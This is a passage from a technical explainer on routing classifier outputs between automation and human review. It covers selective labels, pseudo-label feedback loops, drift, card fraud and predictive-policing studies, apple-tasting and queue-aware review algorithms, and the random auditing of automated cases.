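A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups, so the first cut-off falls between them, in the centre right group. The learner then selects cases near the cut-off for labelling, because it is least certain about them, and all of these come from the centre right group. It settles on a cut-off in the middle of that group and misclassifies the whole centre left group, an error rate of 5%. A cut-off just to the left of the centre left group would have an error rate of 2.5%. More labels never fix this, because the learner is "mistakenly confident" about the centre left group and never selects cases from it.

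A more flexible model could fit all four groups, but it would also have no labels from the centre left group. Dasgupta and Hsu's own method sorts the cases into clusters and samples at random within them. The learner mostly stops sampling a cluster only after the labels sampled from it agree.

The favourable results also come from experiments in which the researchers could test the finished model on cases of every kind. A team whose only labels come from the queue can't do this. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the selection rule gives some cases no chance of a label, their weighted estimate of a model's loss omits those cases' contribution. In world B, their method gives 3%, as inverse-probability weighting does, but the true rate is 5.4%. A team can therefore use active learning to train a good model on reviewed cases and still be unable to tell how good it is.

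### Storing automated answers as labels

Each month the log contains 80,000 rows with no label. A team that wants more training data may label them with the model's own answers, called pseudo-labels.

Retraining on reviewed cases can work well. In *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Deep Image Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), people label the images a neural network is least certain about, and the network's confident answers become labels for many of the others. The method was more accurate than competing methods on face and object recognition and needed fewer human labels. It erases the network's labels after each round of training and lets the updated network assign new ones, so a wrong label need not be permanent.

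Suppose the team in world B stores them permanently instead. Only 2,400 of the month's 100,000 labels are wrong, so the data look clean. But all 27,000 stationery purchases are now labelled office supplies, including the 800 that belong in inventory. Training on those labels moves the model's score for these purchases from 0.97 towards 1.00, while its accuracy on them stays at 97%.

The pseudo-labels also make the model look better than it is. Each automated answer is compared with a stored label that is the same answer, so accuracy above the threshold appears to be 100%. If the team recalibrates the scores on these data, it will release more cases without review. In the earlier calibration table, the upper reviewed band had an average score of 0.875 and an accuracy of 87.5%. The lower automated band had an average score of 0.94 and now appears to have an accuracy of 100%. A straight line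 between those points reaches 90% accuracy at a score of about 0.89, so some cases that used to go to people are now automated and receive pseudo-labels too.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models that train on their own past outputs. Retraining can both make a model more useful and amplify its biases, but the bias has an upper limit if the model stays calibrated. Models whose outputs resemble random samples from the data tend to be more stable. In the stationery example, a model that chose inventory for a random 3% of purchases would keep the proportions right but be wrong on about 5.8% of purchases, compared with 3% for a model that always chose office supplies. The need to get individual cases right is therefore a good reason to use the less stable model.

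*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, 2024) treats data collection, training and prediction as one repeating process and works out its long-run limits for both self-reinforcing and self-dampening feedback.

Requiring two models to agree before storing a label reduces errors but doesn't remove errors that both models make. Huang, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, tested this on 2,000 payment records that experts had labelled. For each record, two language models each had to pick a merchant from about 20 candidates or answer that there was no match. When both gave the same answer, it became the label.

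| Type of label | Labels | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant chosen | 938 | 5 |
| No match | 695 | 46 |
| None (sent for review) | 367 | n/a |

The labels were 96.9% correct overall, compared with about 94.7% for either model alone at the same thresholds. But in 46 of the 51 errors, both models missed a merchant that was on the list. All 46 remained when the researchers removed the confidence thresholds. Huang and colleagues point out that anyone who reviewed only the disagreements would miss these errors, and recommend checking a sample of the agreed labels too. They haven't yet trained a model on the labels, so the effect on the next model is unknown.

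### Drift among automated cases

Suppose that in world B the branch that resells stationery expands. Its purchases grow from 1,000 a month to 5,000, while the other branches' combined purchases fall by the same amount. The model is still wrong on 80% of the branch's purchases, so its errors there rise from 800 to 4,000. Total confident errors rise from 2,400 to 5,600, and the error rate among automated cases rises from 3% to 7%.

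Reviewers still see 20,000 cases and overturn 3,000, so the review log does not change. The average score of the automated cases also stays the same, because the model can't distinguish the branch's purchases from the others. But the share of the model's errors that reviewers catch has fallen from 56% to 35%. If the team stores automated answers as labels, it adds 5,600 wrong labels a month instead of 2,400.

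Reviews can reveal drift that lowers the model's scores, because the affected cases then join the queue. Drift that leaves the scores high is more dangerous, and in fraud it may be deliberate. Leitão and colleagues note that fraudsters change their strategies in response to detection systems. A thief whose payment goes through also has good reason to use the same method again.

Monitoring the inputs can help. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) reports that researchers mostly diagnose drift in card fraud only after a system's error rate has risen, and proposes measuring changes in the transactions instead. That would catch a sudden surge of purchases in a new country, but not the branch's growth, which doesn't change any recorded input.

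Labels that don't depend on the model's score can catch both. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), a language model judges business conversations, and people independently label a sample of them so that operators can detect drift.

### Evidence from card fraud

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) tested how a fraud model learns from its own alerts. They used more than 75 million online card payments from Europe, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, in two sets from 2013 and 2014–2015. Every day the model ranks the payments by risk, and investigators check the 100 riskiest cards by phoning the cardholders. This system sends people the cases most likely to be fraudulent, whereas the invented system sends those its model is unsure about. A payment that looks safe still gets no prompt check.

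Labels for the payments that investigators don't review arrive later. Some customers dispute a payment, and after a set period the company treats all undisputed payments as genuine. Any fraud that neither the investigators nor the customer notices is therefore labeled genuine in the training data. The researchers simulated a seven-day delay.

They trained random forests on different selections of labels. Alert precision is the share of the payments a model ranked riskiest that were fraudulent, and the AUC measures how well a model ranks all payments. The table shows the results for 2014–2015.

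| Training data | Alert precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Both, in two models with averaged scores | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Prompt labels for every recent payment (impossible in practice) | 0.63 | 0.96 |

The model trained only on investigators' labels was better at choosing which cards to check than even the model with prompt labels for everything, but it was the worst at ranking payments in general. An operator who measured only alert precision, the figure available the same day, would have missed this weakness. The 2013 data showed the same pattern.

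The best arrangement trained separate models on the two kinds of label and averaged their scores. It was also less affected by drift. When the researchers joined payments from two months far apart to create a sudden change, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% for the combined model and by 12.5% for the model trained on delayed labels. The model that received labels promptly for every payment also outperformed the one whose labels were a week old, so recent labels matter.

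Dal Pozzolo and colleagues then tried to correct the investigators' labels by weighting. Alert precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68 on the later data and from 0.73 to 0.59 on the earlier data, and the AUC fell slightly on both. They used a different version of the random forest for this test, so the weights may not explain the whole drop. But the weights reduce the influence of the payments that most resemble fraud, which could plausibly make the alerts worse. Weighting did improve the model when the researchers instead drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500.

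They rejected active learning because investigators have to find as many frauds as possible and would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. Checking such a payment also means not checking a riskier one. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) later examined active learning in a system with the same kind of fixed daily limit on alerts.

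### A model of runaway feedback

In the fraud data, delayed labels arrive for payments that nobody checked. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse what happens without such labels in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police.

In the simplest version, one officer visits one of two areas each day. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added. The mix of balls is the system's estimate of where crime happens, and it also sets the chance that the officer visits each area.

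If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix settles at a proportion that depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the system doesn't learn that the areas are alike. If the rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets every visit. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls in the urn and crime rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the chance that the next new ball is for area B is

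$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. When B has half the balls, it receives 52.4% of the new ones, and when it has 60%, it receives 62.3%. B always receives a larger share of the new balls than it already has, so its share keeps growing until it gets all the visits. Allocating visits in proportion to crime would give B 52.4% of them.

That result describes the very long run. On average, $n_B$ grows roughly in proportion to $n_A^{\lambda_B/\lambda_A}$, here $n_A^{1.1}$. Starting from 50 balls of each colour, B would reach 90% of the balls only after more than a trillion recorded crimes. A larger gap between the areas speeds up the process, as does discarding old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round.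 Over 1,000 days, the share of visits sent to the area with more crime moved towards 100%, when it should have been 56.7%.

The runaway result depends on all the records coming from places the officer visits. Residents report crimes from both areas, wherever the officer goes. If reports count as much as the officer's own finds and both reflect the true crime rates, the formula in the paper gives area B 53.6% of visits in the 10% and 11% example, close to the correct 52.4%. In the Oakland example, it gives about 60%, when the correct share is 56.7%. A second source of records therefore removes most of the distortion but not all of it. Ensign and colleagues warn that real crime reports are noisy and skewed by area, which would weaken this benefit.

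They also propose a correction for the officer's own finds: discard each one with a probability equal to the chance of visiting that area. If the officer goes to area A on 90% of days, the system drops 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. It then adds records at these rates:

$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times \lambda_A \times 0.1 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.1 \times \lambda_B \times 0.9$$

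In both areas, the recorded crime rate is 0.09 times the true crime rate, so the records show the right proportions. However, if the areas have equal crime rates, the system discards 82% of what the officer finds. Inverse-probability weighting would also give the right proportions, without discarding records.

With the correction, the simulated urns moved to approximately the right shares. The researchers also ran PredPol, a commercial policing program, for a simulated year, 300 times. Its predictions varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right level. Filtering the data in this way brought the predictions close to the correct share on average, although they remained noisy.

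The correction works only while both areas have some chance of a visit. If the officer never goes to area A, there are no finds there to keep or discard. A confidence threshold has this problem from the start, since cases above it are never reviewed. Routing rules have it too if they stop collecting labels for a kind of case once they classify it as safe.

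## Routing rules that learn from their own reviews

A review corrects the case at hand and produces a label that can improve later routing decisions. The usual rule is to automate a case when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of a review, but this comparison leaves out the value of the label.

Suppose a new kind of case starts to arrive, and the operator thinks the model is equally likely to be 99% or 84% accurate on it. As in the invented system, one wrong answer counts as much as ten reviews, so a rule that considers only the current case will send it to review if the chance of error is above 10%. The average chance of error is 8.5%, so the rule will automate this case and all later ones of the same kind.

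Thirty reviews would distinguish the two accuracies about 96% of the time. They cost 3 units and prevent about 2.55 errors, at one unit per error, so their net cost is about 0.45 units. If the accuracy is 84%, reviewing the next 10,000 cases costs 1,000 units and prevents 1,600 errors, a net saving of 600 units. The chance of that saving is worth far more than the cost of the thirty reviews.

### Apple tasting

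*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) provides the basic theory. Software sees a series of apples and decides whether to taste or discard each one. It makes a mistake if it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one, but it learns whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Tasting corresponds to review, and a good apple to a wrong answer, since wrong answers are the cases worth a reviewer's time. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an example, because people often don't check the emails that a filter classifies as spam.

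Suppose that software which learned the truth about every apple would wrongly taste at most $M_+$ apples and wrongly discard at most $M_-$. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into software that learns only from tasting and makes, over $T$ apples, an average of at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

mistakes. A simple argument gives the second term. Let the software taste each apple it would otherwise discard with probability $p$. This wastes at most $pT$ tastes. Each of the $M_-$ wrong discards goes unnoticed until a random taste exposes it, which takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so these discards cost $M_-/p$. The total, $pT + M_-/p$, is smallest when $p = \sqrt{M_-/T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{TM_-}$.

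With $M_+ = 10$ and $M_- = 4$, a learner with full information would make at most 14 mistakes. A learner that gets feedback only from tasting makes up to 410 mistakes over 10,000 apples, with 2% of the discards tasted at random. Over a million apples, the limit rises to 4,010 mistakes but falls from 4.1% to 0.4% of all apples.

Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule in the set under consideration fits every label, the average number of mistakes stays constant, grows with $\sqrt{T}$ or grows in proportion to $T$. If every label is visible, only the first and last are possible. One of their examples, applied to routing, is a model that is wrong on exactly one kind of case, out of an unlimited number of kinds. Software that saw every label would identify that kind after one mistake. If the software sees labels only for reviewed cases, it has to search for the bad kind, and its mistakes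 grow with $\sqrt{T}$. If the model is instead wrong on every kind but one, the software can review everything until it finds the exception, making only one mistake.

The rule doesn't have to make random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a widely applicable method that makes none, and its mistakes grow only slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$. An operator with a backlog can also choose the order of the cases. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) show in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* that this freedom adds a fourth possibility, in which mistakes grow without limit but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases.

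### How a greedy rule gets stuck

A greedy rule treats its current estimates as the truth and never reviews a case just to learn from it. Consider a confidence level at which the model is right 70% of the time. At the invented system's costs, people should review all of these cases. Suppose a greedy rule reviews the first three and automates the level once at least 90% of the answers reviewed so far are right. The chance that the first three answers are all right is

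$$0.7^3 = 0.343$$

The rule then automates the level with an estimated accuracy of 100%. The level produces no more labels, so the estimate stays at 100% however many wrong answers follow. If the rule checks again after every later label, it has more chances to stop too early, and the probability that it does rises to about 38%.

Regret is the extra loss a rule incurs compared with the best rule that knows the true accuracies. Here automating incurs a loss of 0.3 per case and reviewing incurs 0.1, so regret grows by 0.2 per case for as long as the system runs. After 10,000 cases, it is equivalent to 2,000 wrong answers.

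The greedy rule eventually corrects estimates that are too low. If a level is right 95% of the time, there is about a 14% chance that at least one of its first three answers will be wrong, in which case the rule will keep reviewing the level. Those reviews produce more labels, which eventually bring the estimate close to 95%. An estimate that is too high, however, can end the reviews that would have corrected it.

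*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) works out the best rule for a simple version of this problem, in which cases are alike and the operator weighs losses incurred while learning against future benefits. The rule is a threshold that becomes stricter as labels accumulate. In lending, for example, where only approved applicants reveal whether they repay, the lender should at first approve some people who look slightly too risky and later stop doing so. Similarly, a routing system should send new kinds of cases to review generously at first. Each kind of case gets its own threshold.

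How long a policy should keep learning depends on how much later cases count. An earlier version, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020), covers an endless series of cases in which later ones count as much as early ones. The best policies then never rule out accepting the next case. If later cases count for less, the best policy can stop accepting cases for good, even though stopping might be a mistake.

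### Reviewing until the evidence is strong

Saketos and colleagues designed an algorithm to avoid this trap when reviewers have a queue. Every question arrives with one of $K$ confidence levels, each with its own unknown accuracy. The cost in each round is

$$c_{\text{hold}}\,B + c_{\text{exp}}\,A + c_e\,(1 - A)(1 - Y)$$

where $B$ is the number of questions waiting, $A$ is 1 if the system sends the question to an expert and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right. The three constants are the costs of keeping a question waiting for one round, of a review and of a wrong answer.

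Their algorithm, KL-PBD, repeats four steps:

1. For each level, count the finished reviews and the share of them in which the model was right.
2. Calculate a lower bound on the level's accuracy. A level without labels gets a bound of zero.
3. Work out the best accuracy threshold for the current queue, as if the lower bounds were the true accuracies.
4. Send the question to an expert if its level's lower bound is below that threshold.

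The lower bound is the smallest accuracy that the labels don't yet rule out. If the model was right in a share $\hat{h}$ of $N$ reviews at some level, the bound is the smallest $q$ for which

$$N\left[\hat{h}\ln\frac{\hat{h}}{q} + (1 - \hat{h})\ln\frac{1 - \hat{h}}{1 - q}\right] \le \ln T + \ln\ln T$$

The bracketed expression, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly an accuracy of $q$ fits the observed share. The right-hand side sets how much evidence the algorithm requires, an amount that increases slowly with the number of rounds, $T$.

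For 100,000 rounds, three right answers out of three give a lower bound on accuracy of about 1%, so the algorithm keeps sending cases for review. At the invented system's costs and with no queue, reaching the 90% threshold would take 133 right answers in a row, which a level that is right 70% of the time has practically no chance of producing.

The caution costs some unnecessary reviews at levels that are good enough to automate:

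| True accuracy of the level | Reviews before automation | Extra cost per review | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | About 5,900 | 0.02 | 118 |
| 95% | About 840 | 0.05 | 42 |
| 99% | About 200 | 0.09 | 18 |

Levels close to the threshold need the most labels, although each unnecessary review there adds little regret. Very close to the threshold, the algorithm may never collect enough labels, but then the choice of whether to review hardly matters. Saketos and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with ten levels, five above the threshold and five below, all at the same distance from it. Over 200,000 rounds, regret was 250 when that distance was a quarter of a percentage point, nearly 1,600 when it was about 2 points, and 235 when it was 15 points.

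They prove that if every accuracy is at least a fixed distance $\gamma$ from the thresholds (ignoring exact ties), regret grows in proportion to $K \log T / \gamma$. In the worst case, it grows roughly with $\sqrt{KT}$. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better than either rate. With ten times as many questions, the worst-case limit roughly triples, while the regret of a greedy rule that has stopped too early rises tenfold.

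### Cautious and greedy rules on the same questions

Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm with three small Qwen language models on questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exams). A model answered each question 20 times, and the level was the number of answers that agreed. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round in the queue. The experts could hold at most eight questions at once and finished one in about 35% of rounds.

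For each of the nine pairs of model and question set, they ran every rule 100 times on 100,000 questions. The greedy rule was KL-PBD with the observed share of right answers in place of the lower bound. Another rule treated the confidence score as the true accuracy and did not learn. KL-PBD+ is a variant of KL-PBD that requires less evidence. The table shows average regret for four of the pairs.

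| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Trusts the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, NuminaMath | 299 | 115 | 1,141 | 102 |

Trusting the score worked well where the score was nearly calibrated. On the last pair it did slightly better than KL-PBD+ and much better than KL-PBD. It failed on the medical questions, because even when all 20 of Qwen3-4B's answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. A team without labels for its confident cases can't tell whether its score is calibrated well enough to trust.

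The greedy rule's regret varied widely between runs, which its averages don't show. On Qwen2.5-0.5B and NuminaMath, it ranged from 11 to 10,658. The best run had lower regret than KL-PBD+'s average, and the worst had roughly ninety times that average. An operator deploys a system once, so their result would depend largely on luck with the first few labels at each level.

Runs with fewer reviews tended to have higher regret. The correlation between review count and regret was between −0.95 and −0.85 for each of the nine pairs. The worst runs would look the most efficient on a manager's dashboard, because they would show a short queue and little work for the experts. KL-PBD+ showed neither this correlation nor the wide spread.

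Rules that learned the accuracies but ignored queue length did even worse than the greedy rule in most tests. On eight of the nine pairs, their regret was 24 to 450 times that of KL-PBD+, because they kept sending questions to experts who were already busy. So a routing rule can fail by collecting too few labels or by filling the queue to collect more.

These results come from small models and from questions drawn at random from a fixed collection, so accuracy at each level stayed the same. The experts were also always right.

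### Mistakes against extra reviews

An operator may not want to decide how many extra reviews are worth doing to prevent one mistake. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) count mistakes and reviews separately in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. Their software starts with a fixed set of candidate rules, each of which either answers a case or sends it for review. They compare its results with those of the rule that sends the fewest cases for review among the candidates that never make a mistake.

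The software drops any candidate rule that a review shows to be wrong. When the remaining rules disagree about whether to review a case, the software sends it for review with probability $p$ and otherwise gives one of the proposed answers. The set of rules always includes one that sends everything for review, so every case that the software might automate has a chance of at least $p$ of being reviewed.

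Reviewing a random fraction $p$ of $T$ cases adds about $pT$ reviews. A bad rule stays in use until a random review catches one of its mistakes, so the number of mistakes is roughly proportional to $1/p$. With 100,000 cases, raising $p$ from 1% to 10% increases the extra reviews from about 1,000 to about 10,000 and cuts the limit on mistakes to a tenth. Gangrade and colleagues prove that software can keep mistakes to about $T^{\mu}$ and extra reviews to about $T^{1-\mu}$, for any $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and that no method can improve on this trade-off. If mistakes and extra reviews matter equally, both grow with $\sqrt{T}$.

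The comparison with a rule that never errs sets a high standard. In world B, no rule can separate the branch that resells stationery from the others, so the only way to avoid every error is to send all 27,000 stationery purchases to people. That would catch 800 errors at about 34 reviews each, and the operator is willing to do only ten reviews per error.

Gangrade and colleagues had a similar problem in their experiments on pictures of everyday objects and gas sensor readings. None of their 600 candidate rules was free of mistakes, so they dropped a rule only when its share of mistakes exceeded a small tolerance. The resulting combinations of mistakes and reviews came close to the best that an analyst with every label could have picked afterwards. But tolerating a small share of mistakes brings back the problem of averages, since 800 errors in 27,000 purchases is only 3%.

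### Keeping errors under a limit

Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, 2025) set a limit on the error rate and try to meet it with as few tests as possible. Their example is a hospital that decides which patients to test for a disease. The chance that a patient has the disease follows the same logistic formula as in the simple fraud model, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, but here $z$ is a weighted sum of recorded facts such as fever and blood oxygen. The hospital doesn't know the weights and learns them from the patients it tests.

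A patient with $z$ near zero could easily be sick or healthy, so the hospital tests patients whose $z$ lies within some distance of zero and classifies the others without a test. The chance of misclassifying an untested patient is $1/(1 + e^{|z|})$. If the hospital knew the weights and the mix of patients, it could work out the smallest distance that keeps the average error rate under the limit.

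The algorithm, SCOUT, estimates both and adds a safety margin that shrinks as labels arrive. Baharav and colleagues prove that the error rate stays under the limit at all times, with a probability the hospital can choose in advance. SCOUT uses more tests than a hospital that knew everything from the start, and the number of extra tests grows with $\sqrt{T}$. In simulations, the error rate began far below the limit and approached it without exceeding it. The ideal rule has no margin, so it often went slightly over the limit by chance.

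The guarantee depends on the logistic formula being right for patients SCOUT doesn't test. SCOUT learns the weights from patients near the middle of the range and applies them to the untested patients at the extremes. If the formula is wrong there, the error rate can exceed the limit and nobody could tell from the labels, as with the old accounts in the fraud example.

The proof also restricts the size of the facts and weights, so that $z$ always lies between −1 and 1. Every untested patient then has at least a 27% chance of being misclassified. To keep errors below 5% of all patients, the hospital would have to test at least 81% of them. SCOUT as analysed is therefore far from automating 80% of its cases, although the researchers expect newer statistical bounds to allow a wider range for $z$.

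### When reviewers are scarce

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study social media platforms, which have far more posts than humans can review. They cite figures from 2023 of about 60 billion Facebook posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer.

In their model, every post belongs to a type. The software sees only the type, while a review reveals whether the individual post is harmful. The value of a review depends on how much posts of the same type differ. If every post of a type is slightly harmful, the software can remove them all and a review adds nothing, even though the type is close to the borderline. If half the posts of a type are very harmful and half are harmless, any single decision for the type will be wrong about half of them.

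Their first algorithm sends a post for review when the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the cost of lengthening the queue, which it estimates from the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Posts do harm for as long as people can see them. Regret under this rule grows with the square root of a post's maximum lifetime, whereas it grows in direct proportion to that lifetime for platforms that rely only on software or only on people.

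The problem is harder when the software must also learn how harmful each type of post is. A common approach is optimism, which here means assuming that a review is as useful as the evidence allows. Lykouris and Weng show that optimism alone isn't enough, because it counts only the review's benefit for the current post. For example, if nobody knows whether a new slang phrase is an insult, reviewing one post that contains it prevents at most one error, but the label can improve decisions on thousands of later posts.

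Their solution is a second queue for posts that people review mainly for their labels. A post joins it when the software is too uncertain whether to keep or remove posts of that type. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds at most one at a time, so learning can't crowd out other work. The extra regret from not knowing the types in advance shrinks towards zero as the system runs. They argue that setting aside a fixed share of reviewers for labelling would waste capacity when the number of posts changes.

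### Where the guarantees stop

Regret compares a rule with the best rule that uses the same information. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the ideal rule is based on the true accuracy of every confidence level but can't divide a level, and the researchers say that their regret excludes errors from the choice of levels. If the 27,000 stationery purchases in world B make up one level, its accuracy is 97%. KL-PBD would review about 380 of them and then automate the rest. The ideal rule would automate them too, so the 800 errors a month that follow add nothing to regret. About 14 of the 380 reviewed purchases would have come from the branch that resells stationery, and about 11 of those would have been wrong, but the algorithm records only that 11 of the 380 were wrong.

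The software could instead learn a separate accuracy for each branch, like Wei's parallel thresholds for different kinds of case. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* presents algorithms that learn from the features of each case. In world B, if the company has 20 branches, KL-PBD would need about 133 reviews for each of the 19 whose purchases are all classified correctly, or about 2,500 reviews and 125 hours of work in total. KL-PBD would keep sending the other branch's 1,000 purchases a month to people, who would catch the 800 errors. This is little work, but the software needs the branch as an input, and dividing cases by every recorded fact would leave too few in each group to learn from.

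The guarantees also assume correct labels, and reviewers' mistakes affect the rules differently. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of wrong answers and never overturn right ones. A level that is right 70% of the time then appears to be right 79% of the time. A rule that weighs costs can still choose sensibly, because the 21% of answers that reviewers overturn is the share that review improves. But a rule with an error limit can exceed that limit, because it counts the missed errors as correct answers. SCOUT counts every tested case as correct, so if 80% of cases get a test and 2% of those results are wrong, the true error rate is 1.6 percentage points higher than the rate SCOUT controls.

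Most of the guarantees also depend on stable conditions. Saketos and colleagues and Baharav and colleagues assume that cases always come from the same distribution. Lykouris and Weng let the numbers of posts and reviewers change, but not how harmful each type of post is. Gangrade and colleagues allow cases to arrive in any order, even one chosen to cause mistakes, as long as the best rule makes no mistakes on any of them.

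After KL-PBD permanently accepts a level, it gets no labels that would reveal a later fall in accuracy. KL-PBD+ does review accepted levels again, because it requires more evidence as unreviewed cases accumulate, but it does so rarely. Suppose 27,000 cases a month arrive at a level with an observed accuracy of 97%. By the algorithm's formula, after a year it reviews about one case in 13,000. If accuracy then fell to 80%, more than two months would pass on average before a reviewer saw a wrong answer, and by then about 13,000 wrong answers would have gone out.

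Under stable conditions, further reviews of a level that is clearly good enough only add to regret, so a rule designed for low regret keeps them to a minimum. To notice a later change, however, the operator has to keep doing these reviews, for example by permanently reviewing a small random share of automated cases.

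## Random audits of automated cases

Random audits can provide labels for automated cases, which routing otherwise leaves unlabeled. Suppose the operator of the invented system randomly selects 1,000 of each month's 80,000 automated cases for human review. Every automated case then has a 1 in 80 chance of review, whatever its score, so overlap holds. Inverse-probability weighting also works again, because each audited case counts as 80.

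A permanent audit also reveals drift faster than KL-PBD+. After accuracy at a level fell to 80%, KL-PBD+ took more than two months on average to show a reviewer one wrong answer. That level has 27,000 cases a month, so an audit of 1 case in 80 would cover about 11 a day, and about two of them would be wrong.

### What 1,000 audits show

The audit would find about 5 errors in world A and 30 in world B, where about 10 would come from the branch that resells stationery. Multiplying by 80 gives 400 and 2,400, the true totals. Any one sample can be lucky or unlucky, so the operator also needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated in a way that captures the true rate for 95% of samples. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ audited cases is wrong, the usual formula is

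$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 30 errors in 1,000 cases, the formula gives an error rate between 1.9% and 4.1%. It is unreliable for small counts such as 5, so the table uses an exact method based on the binomial distribution.

| Quantity | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 1,000 audits | 5 | 30 |
| Error rate among automated cases | 0.2% to 1.2% | 2.0% to 4.3% |
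| Confident errors a month | 130 to 930 | 1,600 to 3,400 |
| Model's total error rate | 3.1% to 3.9% | 4.6% to 6.4% |
| Share of all the model's errors that reviewers caught | 76% to 96% | 47% to 65% |

The two worlds had identical logs, but the audit gives them ranges that don't overlap. Without the audit, the total error rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 83%. The audit takes 50 hours, compared with 1,000 for the queue.

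The width of the interval depends on how many cases people audit and hardly at all on how many the system automates, so a company with 8 million automated cases would learn about as much from 1,000 audits. Halving the width takes four times as many audits. But 200 audits, or 10 hours of work, would usually be enough to tell the two worlds apart. An operator who assumed world B after finding three or more errors, and world A otherwise, would be right more than nine times in ten.

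The audit would include 12 or 13 of the branch's purchases, and reviewers would move about 10 of them from office supplies to inventory. Someone who read all 30 corrections would probably notice that so many were the same. As before, comparing accuracy with scores would not be enough to reveal the branch.

Smaller groups are easier to miss. If a group makes up a share $g$ of the automated cases, the chance that $n$ audits include none of it is about $(1-g)^n$. The branch accounts for 1.25% of automated cases, so 1,000 audits would almost never miss it, but 200 would miss it 8% of the time. For a group of 100 cases, 1,000 audits would miss it 29% of the time and otherwise usually include only one or two of its cases, too few to show a pattern.

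The audit also supplies the evidence the team lacked when it lowered its threshold to 0.85. Each month, it would sample about 62 of the 5,000 newly automated cases. That sample would contain about 5 errors if the error rate is still 8%, and about 10 if it has doubled. One month of audits couldn't distinguish between these rates, but three months probably would.

Reviewers have to label every case in the sample. Suppose they skip 100 of the 1,000 cases because they are hard to judge, and find 27 errors in the other 900. Without assumptions about the skipped cases, the share of errors in the sample could be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%. The audit misses any errors in the skipped cases, which probably have a higher error rate than average.

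The confidence interval also leaves out the auditors' own mistakes. If auditors in world A wrongly overturn 1% of the right answers, they add about 10 false errors to the 5 real ones. If auditors in world B miss half of the wrong answers, they record 15 of the 30. Auditors in both worlds would then report 15 errors. Operators can remove most of the false errors by having a second person check every overturned answer, and can reduce the misses by hiding the system's answer from auditors.

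### When an audit finds no errors

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 1,000 audits without an error, the error rate could still be 0.3%, or 240 wrong answers a month.

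The rule also gives a rough sample size for finding rare errors. In the table, the audited cases come from the month's 80,000 automated cases, and a reviewer checks 20 cases an hour.

| Confident errors in the month | Chance that 1,000 audits find none | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | Almost 0% | 100 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.7% | 600 | 30 |
| 80 | 37% | 2,940 | 147 |
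| 8 | 90% | 25,000 | 1,250 |
| 1 | 99% | 76,000 | 3,800 |

For 8 errors, the rule of three gives 30,000 audits. The true number is a little lower because that many audits would cover a large part of all the cases.

### Sampling what people see on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's reviewers don't see the posts that its language models confidently clear from the review queue, so they can't correct a model that clears a harmful post by mistake. Meta explained in May 2025 that clearing these posts frees reviewers for ones more likely to break a rule. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that the company plans to send more review requests to language models by the end of the year.

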